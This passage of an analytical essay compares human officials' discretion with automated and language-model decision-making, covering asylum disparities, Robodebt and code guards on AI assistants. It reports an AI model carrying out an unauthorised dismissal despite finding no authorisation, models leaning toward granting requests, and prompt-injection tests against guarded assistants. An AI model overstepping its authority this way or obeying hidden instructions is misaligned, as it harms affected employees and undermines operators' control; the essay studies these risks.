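Officials can use an exception to a rule to get around it. American veterans' hospitals could not treat outpatients unless they were awaiting admission and needed something like a blood test first. Doctors put many patients in this pre-admission category who were never admitted. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient treatment, one took 148 patients into the new programme in five months. Over the same period, the number in the pre-admission category fell from 122 to 73, and 51 of those patients moved directly to the new programme. Lipsky infers that doctors had been using the exception to give the treatment they thought right.

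Discretion can also move from one official to another. New York State once imposed severe mandatory sentences on drug dealers, which in principle left judges little choice. Richard Kuh, a district attorney, thought a life sentence too harsh for addicts who occasionally sold a dose of methadone, so he charged them with lesser offences.

These selected cases don't show that adding a rule usually widens discretion. Lipsky called the connection between rules and discretion uncertain. He also noted that police officers who handle gun permits have little discretion, so an official with a few clear rules may have to follow them.

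### The case for judging the person

Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories from police officers, teachers and employment counsellors for disabled people, and published them in *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003). The workers talked about deciding what sort of person was in front of them and what that person deserved, and then following, stretching or ignoring rules to suit. They seldom described their job as carrying out policy. They might spend hours helping someone they judged worthy get money that the rules barely allowed, while giving someone they judged unworthy only what the rules required. People tend to tell stories that show them in a good light, so the collection is better evidence of how the workers reasoned than of how often they bent a rule.

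In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), the political theorist Bernardo Zacka draws on his time as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency. Officials there had to be efficient, fair, respectful and responsive to each client, and these demands often conflicted. If a confused client needs forty minutes of help with a form, the receptionist has to weigh that need against those of everyone else waiting. Zacka argues that no rule can settle all such conflicts in advance, so officials need moral judgement. But he found that daily pressure weakens this judgement. Some officials become indifferent, some treat every client as a possible cheat, and some get so involved with a few clients that they neglect the others. His defence of discretion therefore depends on how an agency supports its staff.

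Lipsky thought that society wants public agencies to be both impartial and compassionate, which is why reformers restrict discretion in one period and expand it in another. He also wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to let machines make decisions about people.

The objection to discretion is that the people it disadvantages often don't know an exception was available. Lipsky reports that police officers tend to be lenient with offenders who seem sorry and harsh with those who seem disrespectful, although disrespect is not part of the offence. The Boston applicants whose files went missing had no way to learn that other people's files had been found.

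The veterans' doctors and the Boston housing staff both used exceptions to defeat a rule they disliked, yet many people would approve of the doctors and condemn the housing staff. *Discretion and Rules*, a chapter on how lawyers see the subject, observes that a lawyer's preference for rules or discretion sometimes depends only on how a judge is likely to use the discretion. Similarly, someone who wants clerks to have discretion over fee waivers may just expect them to be generous.

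### How far officials differ

The best-known figures on inconsistency come from American asylum cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. It compared officials in the same office who had decided many claims from the same country. Clerks assigned the cases at random, so each official should have received a similar mix of strong and weak claims.

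*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes an experiment with food inspectors in the Seattle area. An earlier article on the same experiment, by Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the area's food programme, also includes figures from other agencies. The table combines some of those figures with the asylum results.

| Decision | Lowest rate for an official | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum granted to Colombians, judges in Miami | 5% | 88% |
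| Asylum granted to Chinese applicants, officers in one region | 0% | 68% |
| Asylum granted, judges in New York | 6% | 91% |
| Disability benefit granted, Social Security judges | 4% | 98% |
| Violations detected, nuclear safety inspectors | under 10% | over 60% |

If the two Miami judges had heard the same 100 Colombian cases and granted asylum at these rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of them. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap of this size, because a judge with a true grant rate of 50% who heard 100 cases would usually grant between 40 and 60.

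Ranges like these compare the two most extreme officials, who may not be typical. But in Miami, half of the judges had grant rates for Colombians that were more than 50% above or below the court's average. If the average were 40%, for example, half of the judges would have rates below 20% or above 60%.

Some of the differences were related to the judges' backgrounds. Female judges granted asylum at a rate 44% higher than male judges did, and judges who had worked for the immigration authorities granted it less often the longer they had worked there. This fits poorly with Lipsky's view that discretion results from the pressures of the job, since men and women in the same court presumably face similar pressures.

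Ramji-Nogales and colleagues did not recommend more detailed asylum rules, because they had no evidence that the judges disagreed about the law. The judges may instead have differed in how readily they believed applicants, and a longer definition of persecution would not change that. The researchers also rejected quotas, such as a requirement to grant 40% to 45% of claims. The average rate might itself be wrong, and a quota could become outdated when conditions in a country changed. Quotas could also hide disagreement, because two judges who each approved 40 of the same 100 applicants might have approved only a few of the same people.

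The researchers preferred to improve hiring and training, and to have the most and least generous judges hear some cases together to find out why they differed. WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky feared politicians would simply fire the outliers, which he warned would badly damage the judges' independence. This concern does not apply to airline clerks, whom the airline can instruct as it likes.

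Asylum judges see different applicants, so their grant rates are only indirect evidence of how they would treat the same applicant. In Ho's experiment, pairs of inspectors visited restaurants together and scored them separately, and they disagreed in 60% of inspections. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) explains that the inspectors cited major health code items differently even when they agreed about the risks from the food. At one restaurant, both inspectors watched someone make Caesar dressing with raw eggs but disagreed about whether it was a violation.

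The 60% disagreement rate may make individual judgements look worse than they are, as with the strict grading of AI systems on company handbooks. If an inspection covered 25 items and one difference counted as disagreement, two inspectors with only a 3.6% chance of differing on each item, independently of the others, would disagree in 60% of inspections.

Ho mainly wanted to find out whether inspectors could become more consistent. For 16 weeks, a randomly chosen half of the staff spent one day a week inspecting with a colleague and met to discuss the items that caused the most confusion. In their ordinary inspections, these inspectors then recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the control group. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything, so differences between inspectors shrank. Substantial differences remained, but an employer can evidently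 make its staff apply a rule more evenly without replacing them.

### Homelessness caseworkers in St. Louis

Officials can differ in their decisions without each deciding arbitrarily. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2024) looked for patterns in how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned homeless households to services. The records covered about 12,700 households that first sought help between 2007 and 2014, when caseworkers had no explicit formula to follow. The services included emergency shelter and transitional housing, which is more intensive and generally better at preventing a return to homelessness.

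There was no written formula, so the researchers inferred one by having software learn a short decision tree for each service. Each tree was a set of yes-or-no questions at most four levels deep. One tree predicted transitional housing for households headed by a man who earned no more than $666.50 a month, if he had called the city's hotline before or was under 23. The researchers treated these trees as the kind of rule of thumb that Lipsky would expect a busy caseworker to use. They then trained a much more complex model on the same 34 facts about each household.

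The table below gives each model's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random household that received the service above a random one that didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Service | Short tree | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency shelter | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Transitional housing | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Rapid rehousing | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Homelessness prevention | 0.94 | 0.99 |

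Simple rules therefore predicted much of what the caseworkers did, and the complex model predicted a good deal more. The caseworkers' departures from the simple rules must have been at least partly systematic, because no model could have predicted random ones.

The short decision trees were wrong about 3,065 of 12,546 households (24%), and Pokharel and colleagues treated these as the discretionary decisions. They looked closely at 688 households that received transitional housing when the trees predicted a shelter, and 749 that received a shelter when the trees predicted transitional housing. They compared each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size that had the same prediction. Both groups were less vulnerable than the random ones, so caseworkers seem to have kept to the standard decision for the people most at risk.

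The researchers also estimated how much transitional housing would reduce each household's chance of becoming homeless again. The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing stood to gain more from it than the random groups did, and those they moved down to a shelter were not giving up an unusually large benefit. The caseworkers did not have these estimates at the time, which suggests that experience helped them recognise who would benefit.

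Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the caseworkers were very consistent, but their evidence is indirect, because no two caseworkers decided the same household's case. Some of the apparent discretion may have had other causes, such as a lack of free places in transitional housing that night. If agencies served different kinds of people, the model may also have partly predicted which of the 75 agencies a household went to. A predictable decision can still be unfair. A caseworker who always preferred men would be easy to predict, and the short decision tree for transitional housing favours men, though the researchers suggest that health or addiction problems may explain this.

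Three of the same researchers also worked on *Street-Level AI* (2025), in which language models ranked clients from the St. Louis records by priority. The models, which included versions of Llama and DeepSeek, received no worked examples. Their rankings varied widely between models and between runs of the same model, and matched neither the caseworkers' decisions nor standard vulnerability scores. In *Beyond Automation*, Pokharel (2025) cites the two studies together as a reason to keep people involved in such decisions.

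The comparison favours the caseworkers more than it should. The researchers tested the models by repeating the task, but they judged the caseworkers by how well software could predict their decisions. Nobody knows how similarly a caseworker would rank the same hundred families a second time. The models are also older, and they had to rank people by need without the kind of written conditions that an airline gives its assistant.

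### Which causes carry over to a machine

Like clerks, AI systems face conflicting rules and cases that a rule's drafters failed to foresee. If the airline's rule doesn't cover a closed border, the assistant has to fill the gap. Under Davis's definition, an assistant has discretion wherever nothing outside the model prevents it from granting a waiver, however strict its instructions are.

A clerk with forty rules may deliberately choose the convenient one, but a model can drop a rule without a comparable motive. In the handbook tests, GPT-5.5 carried out an unauthorised dismissal without an apparent motive. The harm to the employee is the same either way, but an employer can discipline a clerk who ignores a rule on purpose, while an operator has to change the model, its instructions or the software around it.

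Unlike a human official, an AI assistant can run as a thousand copies at once, so a long queue needn't reduce the attention each passenger gets. But the operator pays for every record the assistant looks up and every minute it spends reasoning, and might save money by choosing a cheaper model or limiting the number of searches. This is a form of the rationing that Lipsky described, except that a manager sets it in advance for everyone.

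Human fatigue has no direct counterpart in AI models. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports on research by Maria Ibáñez and Michael Toffel, who studied 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors. They found that inspectors cited fewer violations as the day went on, and more if the previous establishment had done badly. The previous case could still influence a model if an operator had it handle many passengers in one long conversation, because the earlier cases would remain in its input. Starting a new conversation for each passenger removes that risk.

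A model also doesn't seek promotion, risk punishment by a supervisor or fear attack, which Lipsky counts among the pressures on officials, but its training may have a similar effect. Providers often train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and if raters prefer agreeable replies, a model may learn to grant requests that it should refuse. That would be consistent with several tests of written policies in which models leaned towards permission, though those tests didn't establish the cause.

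Without face-to-face contact, a passenger's writing can still influence the decision, though clothes, accent and tears can't. GPT-4o's decisions in the simulated war crimes appeal were almost unaffected by a sympathetic defendant, but models changed their verdicts on insurance disputes when researchers only reworded the question. A fluent writer might therefore do better than someone with the same problem and poor English. The assistant also can't see signs that a good official would use, such as a client's hands shaking as she insists that everything is fine.

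People do apply rules inconsistently, as the defender says, and the asylum figures suggest that the problem can be worse than a few moody clerks. But a machine can be more consistent than people without following one procedure in every case. Suppose half of an airline's clerks always accept a missed wedding as serious hardship and half never do. Two bridesmaids with identical stories who reach clerks at random will get different answers 50% of the time. If an AI assistant accepts each such story with a probability of 90%, they will get different answers only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

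But if the airline has decided that weddings don't count, the assistant is wrong 90% of the time and the clerks only 50%. The assistant may also be easier to exploit. A bridesmaid who gets a refusal can open a new chat within seconds and try again. Unless the airline's software carries the first refusal over to later chats, three attempts give her a 99.9% chance of at least one waiver.

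## What automation did to officials' discretion

Public agencies began handing routine decisions to computers in the 1960s, which provides a long record for testing the defender's claim that machines apply rules more evenly than people do. Most of this record concerns ordinary software, which follows the same steps for every applicant.

### From the counter to the computer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how two Dutch agencies changed. One awarded student grants, and its officials once judged for themselves whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own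 education.

The agency installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, mainly to store information and print decisions. It needed standard categories to print standard decisions, and standard questions to fill those categories, so automating each step forced it to formalise the one before. By the early 1980s, an official could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and the officials were replaced by clerks who typed in students' forms. A person now examined a case only if the student objected. After another reorganisation in the 1990s, students increasingly entered their own data, and the agency could draw on the tax authority's income records.

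Bovens and Zouridis divide this history into three stages:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles a single case | An official | An official and a computer | A computer, unless the citizen objects |
| What the computer does | Stores data | Assesses the case | Runs the whole process |
| Whose work the agency depends on | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
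| Officials' legal discretion | Ample | Little | None |

Speeding fines went through a similar change. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine, and a judge could consider why the driver had been speeding. Under the new system, a camera recorded the number plate and a central agency sent out a fixed fine without anyone looking at the case. A prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine even if a traffic sign had been missing. The agency had no way to make such an exception, but the law no longer allowed one either, so the loss of discretion was only partly due to automation.

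Defenders of automation can point to real gains. Software's decisions aren't affected by chance observations, such as who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite Dutch research from 2000 which found that decisions complied with the law much better when an expert system, a program containing the relevant rules, supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the system covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. The screen-level agency may therefore be the worst of the three arrangements. An airline would run the same risk if its software checked the ticket dates and a clerk judged hardship. The clerk might take a green tick beside the dates as approval of the whole request.

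This account covers agencies that apply if-then rules to thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. In a later chapter, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) still consider full automation suited mainly to easy cases, where the facts clearly fit the rule.

### The people who write the system

An agency that replaces its officials with software still needs people to interpret the law. Before a program can calculate a grant, its designers have to define every vague term and decide how each rule interacts with the others. Bovens and Zouridis regard these designers, and the lawyers and computer specialists who work with them, as the successors of Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats. In the student grants system, the designers built in a reading of the travel expense rules that the administrative court later rejected.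 A clerk who misread those rules would have affected only the students whose files that clerk handled.

Because system designers in effect draft rules, Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to examine the designers' work and agencies to publish their decision trees. They also recommended hardship clauses, which let an agency depart from a rule when the result would be plainly unjust. They warned that a system without this flexibility could be so rigid that it became arbitrary, because it would ignore facts that ought to matter.

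Stephen Goldsmith and Juncheng Yang, who study city government, similarly expect AI to shift authority towards managers and technical staff, though they think it could also help front-line workers make better decisions. At the airline, whoever writes the assistant's system prompt would hold some of this authority. A sentence in the prompt specifying that "before the notice" means before the notice was first issued would decide the matter for every passenger, perhaps without any senior manager having considered it.

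### Lost discretion or relocated discretion

The public administration scholar Aurélien Buffat called the view that technology reduces or eliminates front-line discretion the "curtailment thesis", and he thought it too deterministic. On the alternative view, technology also gives officials and citizens new resources, and its effect depends on the task and the organisation. For example, a caseworker who can see a client's whole history on screen may find a reason for an exception that a paper form would not have shown.

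Busch and Henriksen, in *Digital discretion*, reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and early 2017. They concluded that using computers to influence or replace officials' judgement can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. An agency might therefore treat people more equally but respond less well to individuals. However, Ranerup, in *Digital discretion*, cites a study of a Norwegian court where technology had no undue influence on discretion, partly because the cases were socially complex and the caseworkers were skilled advocates.

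A larger test comes from de Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, who combined a survey of 549 inspectors from the Dutch food and product safety authority with factual data. They described each inspector's way of enforcing the law along three dimensions:

- Legal: how strictly the inspector applies rules and stresses sanctions.
- Facilitation: how far the inspector explains rules and considers mitigating circumstances.
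- Accommodation: how far the inspector takes account of other people's opinions, such as how colleagues apply a protocol.

An inspector can score highly on more than one dimension. De Boer and Raaphorst also measured how much discretion the inspectors felt they had, on the theory that officials can use discretion only if they believe they have it. They expected automated decision support to make inspectors more legal, less facilitating and less accommodating because it would reduce the discretion inspectors felt they had.

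Automation reduced the inspectors' sense of discretion and made their style more legal. But it also made them more accommodating, contrary to the prediction. The loss of perceived discretion didn't explain these changes in style. The curtailment thesis therefore seems right about how automation feels to officials but incomplete as an explanation of what they do. Inspectors who pay more attention to their colleagues may also become more like them, which would favour the defender. But a survey of styles can't show whether two inspectors would reach the same verdict in the same kitchen, which Ho tested near Seattle.

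De Boer and Raaphorst also cite earlier studies in which automated systems took less account of who the citizen was, and unequal outcomes decreased. In one, software took over from school principals the job of assigning pupils to morning or afternoon classes. This kind of task suits automation because a program can have all the relevant facts and nobody needs to interpret a vague term. The defender's claim is strongest for such tasks.

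### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied the same wrong procedure to hundreds of thousands of people. Under Australian law, many benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services wanted to recover past overpayments by comparing what people had reported with annual tax records. To estimate fortnightly earnings from the annual figures, the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which divided a year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight.

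*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation whose writer prepared an expert report for the official inquiry, explains that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

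A simplified benefit with invented rates shows the error. It pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, so it falls to zero at earnings of $1,100. Three people each earn $26,000 in a year, report everything honestly and receive exactly what the law allows. Averaging assigns each of them earnings of $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle them to only $50 a fortnight.

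| Person | Correct benefit | Benefit under averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $1,000 every fortnight and claims all year | $1,300 | $1,300 | $0 |
| Earns $2,000 and nothing in alternate fortnights and claims all year | $6,500 | $1,300 | $5,200 |
| Claims for 13 fortnights without work, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 and claims nothing | $6,500 | $650 | $5,850 |

Averaging does no harm to someone who claims all year and always earns between $100 and $1,100 a fortnight, because the benefit falls at a steady rate over that range. Errors arise when earnings go outside that range or when the person claims for only part of the year.

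This calculation is consistent in the sense used so far, since two people with the same work history get the same result. But it assigns the same fortnightly income to people whose earnings the law treats differently. Like a record from the wrong date, an annual total is accurate but doesn't show whether the condition was met.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, established in 2022, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. In her preface to the final report (reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" when used without other evidence. The government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission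 into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000 but does not explain whom it counts.

Each debt would have been just as wrong if a clerk had worked out the average by hand, dividing income by 26. People decided to rely on averaging, and Parliament had not told public servants to do so. The department developed the proposal, and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The New Daily reports evidence to the inquiry that public servants ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

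Automation made the error much larger. The department had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand, and staff could ask an employer for pay records. The automated process let the department pursue hundreds of thousands, and recipients had to find old payslips to prove that they owed nothing. An official who looked at the third person in the table would probably have noticed that she stopped claiming when she found a job, but the new process calculated debts without an official looking at the case.

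As the defender argues, an organisation can correct a machine's mistake for everyone at once. Australia's government could have done this with Robodebt at any time, but it first had to accept that there was a mistake. The scheme continued until 2019 despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those decisions helped the people who had appealed, but the method kept producing debts for others. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's prudential regulator. The Federal Court found the method unlawful the same year, and a $1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

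### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the government pays part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, the tax authority took back a family's whole annual allowance if the parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the allowance covered €10,000, and the parents paid €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. They would have had to repay the entire €10,000. If the authority had instead reduced the allowance in proportion to the costs paid, they would have had to repay about €167.

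*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, found that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers for wanting a tough approach to fraud, parliament for passing legislation that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the tax authority for treating whole groups of parents as suspects. The country's highest administrative court had also upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

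Software played a part in the affair. From 2013, the tax authority used a model that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials for checking. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why the model had selected a case.

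The model helped determine which families came under suspicion. The size of the debt depended on the legal rule, and an official who calculated it by hand would also have demanded €10,000. Choosing families at random would have removed the discrimination in selection, but families with a small gap in their records would still have faced ruin.

The two affairs therefore failed for different reasons. The Australian scheme tested something other than the workable condition the law set. The Dutch authority tested the condition it meant to, but interpreted it so severely that more accurate enforcement would have done more harm. A human official might have softened the Dutch rule, much as the American veterans' doctors stretched the category of patients awaiting admission, but the officials in this case mostly didn't. The Dutch benefits law had no general hardship clause until 2020, 18 years after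 Bovens and Zouridis recommended such clauses for automated agencies.

### Language models as caseworkers

Ordinary software can't apply a vague term until a designer has defined it. A language model can interpret the term case by case, as the student grant officials did. *Street-Level AI*, discussed earlier in the comparison with St. Louis caseworkers, is an early test of how well this works, and it found that language models' rankings of homeless households were unstable.

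The researchers used assessments from 2021 to 2024 of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. The records were confidential, so the researchers had to run the models on their own computers. They chose two small ones, Llama 3 8B and a 7B chat model from DeepSeek. Each model compared two households' answers to a long questionnaire and selected which should get transitional housing. It did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm combined the selections into a ranking.

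The researchers ran the process twice with each model and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between Llama's two rankings was only 0.13 to 0.25, depending on the type of household, and DeepSeek's ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A family's place in the queue therefore depended heavily on which run the agency used.

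The same four researchers returned to these records in 2026. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, again had models judge 40% of the pairs and again ran the process twice. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse. One of their models was the same Llama 3 8B, so its results are directly relevant to the earlier ones:

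| Households | Agreement between runs, 2025 (Spearman) | Agreement between runs, 2026 (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.92 |

Kendall's tau is usually lower than the other measure for the same pair of rankings, so the change of measure doesn't explain the rise, and the model was the same. But the researchers had rewritten the instructions several times to make the answers more consistent. The new version defined vulnerability, allowed ties and asked for a short justification, which they found improved consistency. They also set the output's randomness very low and used a second model to extract the final choice when an answer contradicted itself. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

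The early result was therefore a poor guide even to what that small model could do. Whoever writes the instructions also has a great deal of influence. The new prompt defined the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even if it received help now. A city could reasonably prefer another definition, such as the household in most danger tonight. By choosing one, the researchers exercised the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis attribute to system designers, but they did so in a sentence of ordinary English that any employee could edit.

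A tau of 0.88 still means that the two runs ranked 6% of pairs in opposite orders. These reversals matter most near the cut-off. If a city has 50 places, a family that comes 48th in one run and 55th in the next gets housing only in the first.

Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether the judgements within a single run fitted together. A model contradicts itself if it puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 if there are no such circles and 0 if there are as many as possible. For a large group it is approximately

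1 − 4r

where r is the share of all sets of three households that form a circle. A model that chose at random would produce circles in a quarter of the sets, for a score of about 0. Llama scored 0.87 on families, which corresponds to about one set in 30. Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.79, or about one in 19.

Yet Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run in all three homelessness groups and in a test on emergency patients. Given enough comparisons, the algorithm that combines the choices can average out many contradictions. An agency that only repeated the process and compared the rankings would pick Qwen without learning how often the model's judgements conflicted.

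Neither check shows whether a ranking is right. A model that always put families with a car last could get a perfect score on both. In 2025, the rankings hardly matched the official vulnerability scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. But those scores are a doubtful standard. Critics accuse the questionnaire behind them of bias, and for families and young people, the scores were little better than chance at predicting who received intensive help. By design, the 2026 study did not test whether the models could reproduce experts' rankings.

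An agency that switches models could also reverse its priorities without anyone deciding to. In a separate part of *Street-Level AI*, eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each chose between the households in ten published pairs, ten times per pair. Each model was mostly consistent across repeats of the same pair. But when the researchers gave them only predictions of who would become homeless again, GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always gave the better housing to the household at higher risk, while the other models favoured the one with the better prospects.

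All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and current ones may judge households more coherently. But an agency that must keep records on its own machines may not be able to use the strongest models.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argued in *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019) that officials and algorithms differ most in how they handle a new kind of case. An official can think about what the rule is for and adjust the criteria before deciding. In their account, an algorithm applies the criteria it already has, and at best somebody corrects it after the decision has caused harm. One of their examples is YouTube's automatic moderation, which cut off advertising income from videos by transgender creators. The creators could complain only after they had lost money.

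The Dutch speeding camera fits this description well because it can't detect that a sign is missing. Current language models fit it less well because they can reason at length before acting. Without being retrained, a model can recognize that the airline's rule doesn't cover a border that closed overnight and consider what the airline would want. Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote before such systems were in common use, and their claim that an algorithm can revise its criteria only after a decision is no longer true in general.

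A model that can reason about an unusual case may still make a bad decision. In the handbook tests, GPT-5.5 looked for the authorisation that a dismissal required, found none and dismissed the employee anyway. That rule was clear, and a model that can override it after checking may also misunderstand the purpose of a rule that is unclear.

An official who works out how to handle a closed border will usually remember the answer the next day and may tell colleagues. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh, even if it reasons well, loses its answer when the chat ends unless the operator records it and supplies it to later conversations. If a thousand passengers write in before anyone at the airline has looked at the problem, ordinary software will treat them all the same way, possibly wrongly. A language model may treat some of them better, but it may also invent a slightly different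 rule for each.

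## Checking conditions in code outside the model

The sceptic's fourth premise is that no arrangement around the model can correct its errors without unreasonable expense or effort. The simplest arrangement to test is a code guard, which is ordinary software that checks a condition before an action. Running it takes almost no computation per request, but translating a written policy into code that means the same thing is harder.

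### How a guard works

A company builds its guards before the assistant goes live. Programmers, or a model whose work they review, find the rules that govern each action the assistant can take, such as cancelling a booking. They write each rule as a test on the details of the request and on the company's records. When the assistant later requests that action, a program holds the request and runs the tests. If the request passes, the program carries out the action. Otherwise it sends back a refusal with a reason, and the assistant can try something else.

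A guard for the airline's fee waiver might look like this:

```
when the assistant requests waive_fee(booking):

    notice = the notice now in force for booking.departure_airport

    ordinary = notice exists                              # code can decide
        and booking.purchase_time < notice.first_issued   # code can decide
        and earlier_waivers(booking.passenger) = 0        # code can decide

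    hardship = a supervisor's hardship approval exists for this booking
               # code can find the approval but cannot judge the hardship

    if ordinary or hardship: waive the fee and record the waiver
    otherwise:               refuse and return the reason
```

To write this, the programmer had to choose between the notice's first issue and its latest one, which the airline's wording left open.

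This guard prevents wrongful permissions but not all wrongful refusals. If the assistant tells a qualifying passenger that she has to pay, it never requests the waiver, so the guard never runs. The airline could reduce such errors by running the same tests at the start of the conversation and giving the assistant the result. The guard also doesn't control what the assistant writes, so the assistant may still promise a passenger a waiver that the software then blocks.

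### Effects on violations and completed work

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM used a model to turn policy documents into guard code for each tool. They tested this approach on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and called the results encouraging but preliminary.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four guards by hand for the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench and ran each task five times. The booking software in these tasks carries out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures without guards, the final records were wrong but no tool had reported an error.

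With the guards, the success rate of OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new trials per task produced almost the same gain. Consistency improved more, with the share of tasks that the model completed in all five trials rising from 8% to 26%. The stronger gpt-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test and consider the result only suggestive.

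In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The guarded assistants handled it correctly in all 16 trials, while those without guards did so in at most one of 16. The cancellation guard reads the booking record, so what the customer says doesn't affect it.

The four guards differed in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues checked each refusal against the correct solution to the task. The cancellation guard was right all 161 times it blocked a request. The baggage-charge guard was right twice and wrong 40 times.

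*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured violations directly. The three researchers work for Corners, a South Korean company, and tested their own system, in which a model drafts the rules and ordinary software then checks the drafts for defects. Their assistant ran on gemma-4-26B, a small open model. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules so that the guards would not be graded by their own rules. The table covers only actions that change a record.

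| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Retail, no guard | Retail, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Changes that broke no rule | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The number of permitted changes hardly fell in the airline tasks and rose in the retail tasks, which suggests that the guard did not reduce violations simply by discouraging the assistant from acting. The differences in completed tasks could be due to chance. But on the stricter measure of success in all four attempts, the airline score rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

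Results for a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, give more reason for caution. Violations fell from 359 to 2, but permitted changes also fell, from 54 to 26. Yet the model's success rate roughly doubled, from 22.8% to 46.8%. *PolicyGuard* (2026), another study of the same 50 airline tasks, classes 24 of them as requests that the assistant should refuse. An assistant that never changed a booking might therefore pass nearly half of the test. A much larger share of a real airline's passengers have legitimate requests, and the airline should count how many of those requests its assistant completes.

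Guards can also block much more legitimate work than these figures suggest. Yu and colleagues tested their system on tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads. In the workplace-chat tasks, a repair to the rules stopped the assistant from acting on any target the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many ordinary tasks require the assistant to look up a name or address that the user never typed, and the guard couldn't distinguish these tasks from attacks.

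### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules depend on what the assistant has already done. For example, a shop may require it to confirm who a customer is before opening an order. A guard can enforce such a rule if it records earlier actions and their results.

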